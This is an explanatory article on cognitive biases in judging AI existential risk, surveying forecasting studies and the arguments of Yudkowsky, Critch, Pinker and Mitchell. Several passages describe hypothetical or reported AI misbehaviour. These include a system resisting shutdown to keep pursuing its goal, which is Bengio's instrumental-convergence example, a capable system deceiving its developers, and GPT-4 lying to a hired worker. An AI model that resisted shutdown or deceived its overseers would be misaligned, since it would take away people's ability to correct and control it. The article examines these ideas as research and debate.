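# Cognitive biases in judging AI risk, and the belief that AI can simply be turned off

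## What a cognitive bias is and how judgements of AI risk can be checked

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement that pushes many people's answers in the same direction. Psychologists have catalogued these errors since the early 1970s, often by giving students short puzzles about numbers and probability. Writers on artificial intelligence later used the catalogue to explain why people worry too little or too much about AI. Much of their argument concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Yudkowsky described ten kinds of error that might distort thinking about such risks, but acknowledged that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk. Davies and Roy-Stang compiled a longer list for AI in *Human biases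 and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). For most entries, they could still only propose an experiment to show that the bias affects judgements about AI.

People often say that if an AI system misbehaves, "we can just turn it off". A psychologist would ask why so many people find this obvious, and whether they would still say it if the question were worded differently. An engineer would examine the system itself: where it runs, how many copies exist, who has the authority to stop them, and how long it would take to notice a fault. A forecaster would ask for a probability and a date, then compare the prediction with what happened.

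The three can give different results, because people sometimes hold a true belief for a bad reason. Yudkowsky ends by warning that any true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will resemble at least one psychological error, so a critic should find the factual mistake before diagnosing the psychological error behind it.

### Heuristics, biases and calibration

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a quick and often good answer. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) uses eyesight to explain how a good shortcut can produce a bias. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which works because distant things usually look blurred. But they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air, so someone who knows the weather can predict which way they will err. Averaging many people's guesses cancels out random mistakes but not a bias,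 because a bias pushes the guesses in the same direction.

Judgements of frequency work in a similar way. When asked whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter, most people say more begin with R, because words like "road" come to mind more easily than words like "car". In fact, more words have R as their third letter.

Tversky and Kahneman used "bias" for errors that come from mental shortcuts, or heuristics, whereas in ordinary speech a "biased" person often has something to gain. Several of these errors persisted when they rewarded people for correct answers, and researchers with long training in statistics made similar mistakes on harder problems. The head of an AI company may misjudge its risks because of the share price, a faulty shortcut, or both, but the laboratory experiments on heuristics are evidence only about the shortcut.

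Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about ninety of them happen, and badly overconfident if only fifty do. Few people sort their old predictions by probability, so an overconfident forecaster may never find out. Calibration can only be measured across many forecasts. A single forecast, such as a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, can't be checked this way because it is consistent with either outcome.

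### Three ways to show a bias

The simplest method compares people's answers with a known correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and the other saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8. Their median guesses were 2,250 and 512, respectively, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently worked out the first few steps and then adjusted the result upwards by far too little.

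The same experiment illustrates a second method, which is to ask equivalent questions and see whether the answers agree. Both groups estimated the same product, yet one group's median was more than four times the other's. That discrepancy would show an error even if nobody knew the correct answer.

A third method is to check a record of past forecasts for errors in one direction. Yudkowsky describes a study in which psychology students predicted when they would hand in their theses. On average they took 55 days, 22 days longer than they had expected and 7 days longer than their worst-case estimate. The delay across the group shows a pattern of underestimation, which a single late thesis could not establish.

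The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished correspondence, the fit between a judgement and the facts, from coherence, the fit among a person's own judgements. Equivalent questions test coherence, and the other two methods test correspondence. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence – correspondence distinction*, objects that later writers have used both terms so broadly, including for speed and even evolutionary fitness, that readers can no longer tell what a given writer means by them.

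A person's probability judgements can be coherent and still be wrong. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a gambler who believes that tails becomes more likely after every run of heads. The gambler's probabilities may be consistent with one another, but they are wrong because earlier tosses don't affect the next one. Incoherence is still some evidence of inaccuracy. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) tested poker novices, occasional players and experts on poker probabilities and on an equivalent task using urns. More coherent participants gave more accurate answers, a link that earlier studies had not found. The researchers could check the poker answers because the odds can be calculated.

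### Judging an event that has never happened

AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no right answer to compare with people's estimates and no set of forecasts with known outcomes. Of the three methods, only comparing answers to equivalent questions applies directly.

The Forecasting Research Institute came close to such a test in a survey of the public that accompanied its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers asked people to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). The median answer for AI was then 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2% (1 in 50).

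The comparison is flawed because the follow-up changed two things at once, and the list of rare events may have lowered the answers. Even so, a settled belief should not move that far, which suggests that many respondents had no firm number in mind before they were asked. The result does not show which figure, if either, is near the truth, and it covers only the public. In the discussion beneath *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of the Institute's employees guessed that the wording had affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject.

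A track record can still help at one remove, through forecasts of related events that resolve sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed building "conditional trees" for this purpose. A tree begins with an event due in a few years, such as AI reaching a given score on a programming test. It then asks how likely later events are if that one happens and if it does not, ending with the catastrophe itself. To pick useful early events they defined an evidence ratio, which in simplified form is

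evidence ratio = (gap between the average forecasts in the two cases) ÷ (typical disagreement among forecasters within each case).

Suppose forecasters on average put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the early event happens and 5% if it does not, and typically differ from one another by 5 points in either case. Dividing the 15-point gap by the 5-point disagreement gives a ratio of 3. If the early event is a baseball team winning the World Series, the ratio is close to zero. The ratio measures only how much forecasters think the early event matters, so they could all be mistaken. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that no one yet knew how quickly such links weaken over time.

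The 2022 tournament gives a reason to expect little from scoring short-range forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger said his team had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found hardly any short-run questions on which the two groups differed much. If both groups make the same forecasts for the next two years, scoring those forecasts can't show which group has the better judgement. Karger also cautioned against assuming that the truth lies between the experts' figure and the superforecasters', since both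 could be too high or both too low.

### What people are judging, and who judges

"How dangerous is AI?" combines at least three questions: how capable AI will become, how likely capable systems are to do serious harm, and whether people could stop them. The tournament shows why these should be considered separately. Both groups expected rapid progress, with experts predicting an advanced AI system, defined by a list of many abilities, in 2046 and superforecasters in 2060. But the experts put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the superforecasters put it at 2%. According to Karger, the less worried participants in the debates were more hopeful that developers would align AI systems with human values, and more confident that people would decline to use risky ones.

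The answer to the last question can greatly change the overall estimate. In an invented example, two people agree on an 80% chance that very capable AI arrives, and on a 25% chance that such AI would then start to do catastrophic harm. One thinks people would fail to stop it in 10% of such cases, and the other thinks 50%. Their overall estimates are 2% and 10%, and this fivefold difference comes entirely from their views about control. The off-switch belief, which holds that controlling an AI system is easy because people can always turn it off, affects this part of the estimate. Someone could hold that belief and still be right about how fast AI will improve.

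Survey wording can change how much weight each of these questions gets without anyone noticing. Researchers who polled the audience of a Harvard talk told respondents to assume that AI development would proceed largely unimpeded. That assumption leaves less room for people to intervene, and according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), it may have raised the estimates relative to those in a survey of AI researchers.

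Four groups supply most of the evidence on how people judge AI risk, and each comes with its own problem of selection.

- **The public.** Some polls use nationally representative samples. Others do not: the Institute's survey covered college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with a provocative title about AI and existential risk.
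- **Machine-learning researchers**, who build the systems. Knowing the technical difficulties may make them more worried, while people who think the work dangerous may avoid the career, which would make the remaining researchers look calmer.
- **AI safety researchers** and other specialists in AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 such specialists, notes that people who volunteer for surveys of this kind may be more concerned than experts at large, and that its participants had no track record as forecasters.
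- **Superforecasters**, who do have a track record, earned mostly on questions that resolved within a short time. Whether that skill carries over to the year 2100 is unknown.

The groups overlap, and studies define them differently. In one survey "expert" means someone who trains models, and in another it means someone who studies how models might cause disasters.

The psychological findings also need checking. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that experimenters had already tested the obvious objections and that the results were robust. Since then, psychologists have repeated many famous experiments, often with larger samples. Some well-known findings about bias failed to replicate, and others held up only in a weaker form. For example, Tversky and Kahneman reported that people guessing someone's profession from a personality sketch effectively ignored the base rate, which is how common each profession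 was in the group the sketch came from. Davies and Roy-Stang cite later reviews which conclude that people use base rates but give them too little weight. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that research psychologists greatly overestimated how well results from small samples would replicate. A bias is therefore not well established just because the field is famous, and even a solid laboratory finding needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to judgements about AI.

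People who apply these findings to AI have drawn three incompatible conclusions. Some think the errors make people complacent, because an unprecedented danger is hard to imagine and control seems easy. Others think the errors make people alarmed, because vivid stories of disaster feel more probable than they are. A third group thinks the errors explain little of the disagreement, and that it comes mainly from different evidence and different assumptions about how AI will develop.

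## The view that people underestimate the danger

The case that bias makes people complacent about AI took shape in Yudkowsky's essay, published in 2008 as a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The essay covers threats to humanity's survival in general, including AI. Yudkowsky starts from the premise that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, since companies, governments and reckless scientists all need a world in which to enjoy their gains. He infers that if humanity does destroy itself, it will probably do so by mistake. Errors of judgement can then help cause a catastrophe, as well as distort estimates of its likelihood.

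Several of the experiments he relies on show that people are overconfident. Alpert and Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces, and had them give a range that they were 98% sure contained the answer. Out of 1,000 answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In another study, people predicted when they would finish a task, first realistically and then assuming everything went as well as they hoped. The two sets of predictions were indistinguishable, which suggests that people who try to be realistic still assume nothing will go wrong.

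An engineer who is 98% sure that a new AI system will stay under control may be overconfident, and so may a critic who is 98% sure that it won't. Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. He once gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and later called the statement gibberish.

Groups can also make people slow to react. Latané and Darley let smoke into a room from under a door. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 38% for groups of three and 10% for people sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Each person looks around for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm, so everyone sees calm faces. Yudkowsky offers this as one reason so few people might act on a real threat to humanity.

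Davies and Roy-Stang suggest testing this for AI by surveying people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century above 5%, to see whether those who think others are doing nothing are also the least likely to act. The comparison with the smoke is limited, because everyone in the room could see the smoke, whereas many people don't believe that AI threatens humanity at all. Their disbelief is enough to explain their inaction.

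### Why a disaster without precedent is hard to imagine

Yudkowsky also draws on evidence from outside the laboratory. People who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance even when it costs far less than the damage they should expect. Kates, who studied flood plains in 1962, called their inhabitants "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to treat the largest recent flood as the largest one they needed to worry about.

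After engineers build a dam or levee, Burton, Kates and White wrote in 1978, floods become rarer, people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the floods that still come do so much more damage that the yearly average rises. To take invented figures, suppose a river floods every five years and does $1 million of damage each time, an average of $200,000 a year. A new levee then stops every flood except one that comes every fifty years. If people have built on the low ground in the meantime and that flood does $20 million of damage, the average doubles to $400,000 a year, even though the levee seemed to work for decades.

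Yudkowsky concludes that experiencing small disasters leads people to expect only small ones, and that being protected from small disasters leads them to neglect large ones. Since nobody can remember a human extinction, he expects people to underestimate the chance of one. For AI, the small disasters would be failures such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation or a faulty program that a company withdraws within days. People would learn from these to expect that AI failures can be repaired.

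The analogy between floods and AI is limited because engineers can check residents' expectations against river records, but nobody can make a similar check for an AI catastrophe. A long run of small, repairable failures is also consistent with AI being fairly safe.

Davies and Roy-Stang discuss a related tendency, normalcy bias, in which people keep expecting ordinary life despite strong signs of danger, such as evacuation orders. A March 2024 experiment on jobs came close to testing this for AI. Researchers randomly assigned Americans to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. Anil Menon, a professor at UC Merced, described people's beliefs about automation as "stubborn" in the university's article *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People who ignored a date two years away may have been complacent, but they may also have doubted the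 forecast.

### Two mistakes a developer could make

Yudkowsky wrote about humanity at large, and Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, applied the same kind of argument to the people who build AI. In 2018 he drafted a passage on cognitive biases for a research agenda, but a prospective co-author asked him to remove it, fearing that academic AI researchers knew too little cognitive science. He published the passage years later as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. The agenda, which he wrote with David Krueger, appeared without it as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

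Both texts call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans, even everyone alive acting together, could stop or reverse that change. By definition, nobody can turn off a prepotent system once it is running. The practical problem is whether its developers would recognise it in time.

The first failure Critch describes is that developers do not recognize that a system is prepotent. There was not yet an established science for testing this, so he expected them to rely on intuition, and a capable system might also deceive them. The bias most directly relevant to this failure is the illusion of control, the tendency to expect more influence over an outcome than one has.

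In the second failure, developers know or suspect that the system is prepotent but overrate its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits with humanity's survival. The first failure makes the second more likely, because people who misjudge how powerful a system is will probably also misjudge what it will do with that power. The agenda lists both failures alongside others that don't require cognitive bias, such as poor coordination between development teams and the deliberate release of a technology known to be dangerous.

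Because some psychology findings have failed to replicate, Critch picked biases that he thought had held up well. Where he could, he cited meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, including one of 53 experiments on the illusion of control. This is sensible, but if journals mostly publish positive results, a meta-analysis of published experiments will lean positive too.

The fullest recent review, by Davies and Roy-Stang, started with existing lists of biases from research on project management and organisational change, a website's catalogue and Yudkowsky's chapter. They kept the biases that seemed relevant to AI, then dropped those with weaker evidence or no convincing AI example. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but it relies on their own sense of what is relevant, so the length of their list is weak evidence of how much bias distorts judgements of AI. The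 list also omits two of the biases on which Critch relied, escalation of commitment and mere exposure.

### Optimism bias

Critch uses "optimism bias" to mean people's tendency to believe they are less at risk than their peers. In *When thinking you are better leads to feeling worse*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, about 1,020 people estimated their own and their peers' chances of catching the virus. The average estimates were 32.6 for themselves and 42.1 for their peers. For the chance of dying once infected, the averages were almost identical, at 11.3 and 11.4.

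The difference fits a wider pattern, since people can do more to avoid an infection than to survive one. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* cites a review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, who found that people were less optimistic about events they couldn't control or had already experienced. On that evidence, the developers of an AI system should be more prone to the bias than the public, because they have some control over the system and have never lived through the disaster in question.

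However, the bias itself is in dispute. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, argued that the usual method can find optimism where there is none. In a typical study, people rate their own chance of getting a disease on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), and researchers read a group average below zero as optimism. Harris and colleagues imagined people who know their own futures perfectly. With lung cancer, about 6% will get the disease and answer +3, while the other 94% will not and cautiously answer −1. The group average is then

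0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76.

People's average rating of their own risk can look optimistic even when nobody has made a mistake, because the scale has no number high enough for the few who will fall ill to balance the many who won't. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that allowed for this and two similar problems, and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated the likelihood of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

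Researchers have looked for optimism bias in judgements about AI, but they asked about everyday harm, not extinction. SWPS University's *To nie mnie zastapi AI* ("It's not me that AI will replace") describes a representative survey of 1,029 Poles in the autumn of 2025. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how likely AI was to harm different people's work or private lives. They rated the risk to the average person in their town 1.2 points higher than the risk to themselves and those close to them. The difference was 2.4 points for the average citizen of their country and 3.7 points for the average person in the world. The differences grew as the groups became more distant, but all were small.

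An American survey reported in the Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?* found a wider gap. Nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers in general, but only one in three were concerned about its effect on themselves. Both answers can be right, because someone who expects AI to displace a fifth of all workers can reasonably worry about workers in general and still think their own job is probably safe.

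This comparison doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody could be safer than average if AI killed everyone. Critch suggests that developers would think their own system safer than other companies' systems, or expect it to harm some people but never themselves. A survey could easily test the first idea, since if developers at every leading company called their own system the safest, most of them would have to be wrong. Neither Critch nor Davies and Roy-Stang cite such a survey. Davies and Roy-Stang declined to draw general conclusions because they found that optimism and pessimism can coexist and vary greatly between people.

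### Sunk costs and familiarity

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In a 1985 experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar, when a rival had just begun selling a better one. When the company had already spent 90% of its $10 million research budget on the plane, 85% of respondents chose to spend the rest on finishing it. Only 17% of a second group agreed to spend the same last million on starting such a project, so the money already spent changed people's decisions even though they could not get it back.

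Critch adds that software teams seem especially prone to this, citing a study by Keil and colleagues (2000) of software projects in several countries. He fears that a team that has built a powerful system and found it hard to align would keep working on it when it should switch to a safer design. He cites no study of AI developers. The respondents in the airline example knew that the rival's plane was better, whereas an AI team may honestly disagree about whether its design is failing. A company may also carry on without any bias, because it expects the product to make money.

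The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after meeting it repeatedly. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people Chinese characters, some once and others up to 25 times, and asked them to guess how good or bad each character's meaning was. The more often people had seen a character, the better the meaning they guessed. Bornstein pooled 208 experiments in 1989 and called the effect "robust and reliable". Critch applies it to AI developers, who spend months with a system before its release, so they may come to like it and then take it to be safe.

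That step combines two claims, because people can like a thing without thinking it safe. Yudkowsky's chapter cites some evidence that the two are linked. Finucane and colleagues gave people information about either a technology's benefits or its risks. Those who heard that the benefits were smaller judged the risks to be greater, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky recalls making this mistake himself. He expected more benefit from AI than from any other technology, and at first he felt no anxiety about it.

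For AI, the evidence on familiarity is correlational. *Beyond the machine* cites research in which people who felt better informed about AI were more supportive of its use. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how AI academics and the public judged the prospect of AI being able to optimise itself within ten years. On scales where zero is neutral, the academics averaged 30% for risk and 58% for benefit, while the public averaged 43% for risk and 12% for benefit. Exposure could explain the difference, but so could the academics' knowledge, or the fact that people who like AI are more likely to study it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to spend time with an AI system, then ask everyone how dangerous it is.

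### Scope insensitivity and the main objection

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, is the tendency to respond in much the same way to problems of very different sizes. Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Kahneman and colleagues suggested this happens because people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and decide how much to pay based on how that image makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on the amount.

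The same thing happens when human lives are at stake. Carson and Mitchell described a risk from chlorinated drinking water and varied it from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people. The risk rose about 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

Yudkowsky infers that a danger that could kill 100 million people won't move anyone ten times as much as one that could kill 10 million. He also observes, though he doesn't present it as a finding, that people who would never hurt a child will hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive.

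Critch applies the finding to developers, who might not grasp how much larger the effects of a prepotent system would be than those of an ordinary product. Neither he nor Davies and Roy-Stang report testing this on judgements about AI, and one result in the review counts against it. Scope insensitivity is stronger in decisions that feel close in time and personally near. If people think of an AI catastrophe as remote, they may be more sensitive to its size than people were to the number of birds.

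The main objection to using this bias as evidence of complacency is that it can also make people worry too much. In the bird study, the group asked about the fewest birds offered 4 cents per bird, while the group asked about the most offered less than a twentieth of a cent per bird. Saving 200,000 birds would be worth $8,000 at the higher rate, and saving 2,000 would be worth only 88 cents at the lower one. The two rates are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Similarly, someone who reacts equally to every AI danger may worry too little about extinction, too much about a minor fault, or both.

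Critch concedes that without rigorous methods, AI risks are "liable to be either overestimated or underestimated". He concentrates on underestimates because they could end in catastrophe, while overestimates would mainly deprive humanity of some of the technology's benefits. He also saw no sign in 2018 that exaggerated fears were holding AI back, perhaps because researchers were well funded and mostly optimistic about their work. These are reasons to guard against complacency first, even if people exaggerate the danger just as often.

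## The view that people exaggerate the danger

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, thinks the fearful intuitions about AI are the ones that need explaining. He set out his case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), which Popular Science excerpted as *We're told to fear robots*. In his account, people expect a very intelligent machine to seize power because humans, the most intelligent animals they know, have often done so.

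### Human motives in machines

Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human goals came from natural selection, a competitive process that combined reasoning with urges to dominate rivals and accumulate resources. Engineers don't need to build those urges into a machine. Pinker compares the fear of conquest by AI to a fear that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle. In Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), he accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he told Big Think that the takeover story comes from the myths of Prometheus and Pandora.

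Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, made a similar argument to The Hub (2023) before a public debate on AI and existential risk in June 2023. He said that evolution gave humans, baboons and chimpanzees an interest in rank but gave orangutans no desire to dominate anyone. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* adds the example of female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. These animals show that intelligence can exist without a wish to dominate.

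Yoshua Bengio, who argued the other side of the debate, described a danger that requires no such wish. A system rarely achieves its goal if someone stops it halfway, so staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Controlling its surroundings, including the people in them, helps a system stay in operation. A system told to maximise a factory's output, for example, would have a reason to prevent the manager from switching it off, because that would reduce output. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Commenters beneath *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without addressing it.

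Pinker does address a related worry, that an AI might carry out a badly chosen goal too literally. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam, for example, might flood a town. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what an instruction meant.

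Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation weakens the second half of that reply. If the two are separate, a machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue a different goal. The first half depends on whether testing would reveal the problem in time. Pinker advises simply not building a malevolent machine that nobody could tamper with.

Some of Pinker's supporting evidence is out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle most problems humans can, and he noted that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. By 2023 Max Tegmark, Bengio's debating partner, complained that companies were openly announcing plans to build superhuman AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, although it also cited the 2026 International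 AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not make humanity lose control. People may still project human motives onto machines, but Pinker can no longer cite a lack of AI misbehaviour as evidence.

### Mitchell's charge of speculation

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun. She told The Hub that existing systems "have no desires" and no agency of their own, and that people can hardly help seeing a mind in anything that talks. She thought only deliberate misuse by humans could plausibly lead to catastrophe, and she expected society's many layers of institutions and technology to withstand even that.

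Mitchell's best example is a widely repeated story about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The New York Times had reported that the model hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell found that GPT-4 couldn't access the web. A person had prompted it at each step, suggested using a hiring site and typed everything in. Most people who heard the story without these details would have pictured a machine scheming by itself.

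Mitchell also suggested that people in the field might exaggerate the danger because they want to believe their work matters, and because a company can advertise its product by calling it powerful enough to destroy humanity. These motives could equally lead people to exaggerate AI's benefits, so they don't establish whether the danger is real.

Her point about desires is harder to apply to systems that act for long periods without supervision. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals people have specified, with some autonomy but without human-like intentions. Such a system could do great damage without having any desires. Bengio agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself, but he and Mitchell disagreed about what its successors would be able to do, which is a question about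 technology more than about biases.

Later critics have also called the danger speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) found no sustained self-improvement by AI, no autonomous strategic awareness and no deadly misalignment that resisted correction in the record of 2023–2025. It calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from the growing power of technology companies. Its evidence predates the incidents that Axios described. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) blames bold predictions about AI partly on vague theory and partly on opportunism, and traces such predictions back to the field's early days.

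Some prominent researchers have instead become more worried about AI. Bengio said that recent advances had changed his mind about the danger of superhuman AI. According to LeCun, their fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton had "some sort of epiphany" when he realised that human-level AI might be about 20 years away instead of 50 or 100. Both changed their minds in response to evidence about AI's progress, though that doesn't prove their conclusions are right.

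### Intuitions that evolved before machines

Mitchell's remark that people project minds onto machines describes a form of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities, such as feelings and intentions, to things that aren't human. Psychologists have long studied this tendency. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, which Freire and colleagues describe, people watched an animation of simple shapes such as triangles and circles and interpreted the movements as a story of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

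One explanation is that evolution favoured false alarms. Justin Barrett, a researcher on the psychology of religion, argues that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator can be fatal. Suppose that running away does 1 unit of harm and being caught does 1,000. Someone who runs whenever the chance of a predator is 1 in 100 will be wrong 99 times out of 100. Running a hundred times does 100 units of harm but prevents 1,000, so the habit does more good than harm even though it produces mostly false beliefs.

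In *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to AI, starting from "folk theories", the intuitive rules that people use without scientific training. People use folk psychology to predict creatures with minds and folk physics to predict lifeless objects. Robots and AI systems seem to belong to both groups, and neither existed while these intuitions were evolving. People therefore treat them inconsistently, as animals, tools, toys or children. For example, many viewers feel sorry for a robot dog when someone kicks it, though few feel sorry for a keyboard when someone bangs on it.

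Laakasuo and colleagues mostly describe anthropomorphism leading people to sympathise with machines and trust them, rather than see malice in them, which suggests that its main effect is not fear. In 2017 an algorithm at United Airlines chose which passenger to remove from an overbooked flight. No staff member questioned the choice, and the passenger suffered a concussion and lost a tooth as he was dragged off. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the staff assumed the software was rational and unbiased, but acknowledge that a rigid company hierarchy might explain the staff's behaviour just as well.

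Anthropomorphism can make a machine seem like an enemy, a pet or a wise adviser. Supporting Pinker's diagnosis would require evidence that people who attribute more human motives to AI also give higher estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and that they lower those estimates when the attribution is corrected. Heider and Simmel's experiment with animated shapes doesn't establish either point.

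### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

People also judge risks by how they feel about them. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people faced the risk voluntarily, how new it was and whether it could kill many people at once. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* explains that such studies repeatedly find groups of characteristics that rise and fall together. One group, "dread risk", covers how uncontrollable and catastrophic a hazard seems. Another, "unknown risk", covers how new and poorly understood it seems.

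Hazards that score high on both tend to worry people more than their death rates justify. *Modelling Socio-Environmental Sensitivities* gives the example of nuclear accidents, which people fear more than car accidents even though cars kill more people. Drivers feel in control and can see the benefit of driving.

AI looks like a strong candidate for this effect. In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards, including AI, from 1 to 7 on Slovic's scales. The averages for four of the hazards were as follows.

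| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

The workers found generative AI by far the most unfamiliar of the seven hazards, but they rated only internet browsing as less risky overall. Those who felt more dread about AI rated it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), while how unfamiliar they found it made almost no difference (−0.05). This goes against the idea that people fear AI because it is new. However, the questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images and video, so the workers were probably thinking of ChatGPT rather than a system escaping human control.

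The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether they like it. In Finucane's experiment, for example, hearing that a technology had smaller benefits made people think it was riskier. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, studies of technologies from nuclear energy to genetically modified food have also found that people who see more benefit tend to see less risk.

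The affect heuristic would make people who dislike AI exaggerate its dangers. A representative sample of Germans, covered in PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, saw AI as risky and of limited benefit, as one would expect of people who dislike it. But the heuristic would also make enthusiasts underestimate the dangers, and the people who build AI are more likely than most to be enthusiasts. Critics who use it to discount the public's worry must also apply it to the optimism of engineers.

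### Vivid stories and frightening headlines

Availability is the shortcut of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Films have given almost everyone a ready picture of murderous robots, and writers on AI risk have added stories of their own. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar said that books by Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The scholar added that these stories make the subject easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

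However, a claim can resemble fiction and still be true. Jules Verne described a trip to the moon about a century before astronauts made one. *A detailed critique of one section*, a reply to Pinker, makes the related point that people's emotions about a risk have no bearing on whether it exists.

Availability bias can also make people overlook a danger that nobody remembers, as it does on flood plains. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) note in *AI Risk Skepticism* that a very sudden rise in AI's abilities is hard to imagine, as most exponential growth is, but that this doesn't make it less plausible. Films might lead the same person to expect an army of robots and overlook a less dramatic failure.

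Researchers have to show vivid material to some people and not to others to see how it affects judgements. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which people worked with an AI system to write scenarios about how a policy risk would affect their own lives. Distant risks felt closer to them afterwards. But a risk can feel closer without seeming more probable, and the experiments compared each personalised scenario with only one ready-made story.

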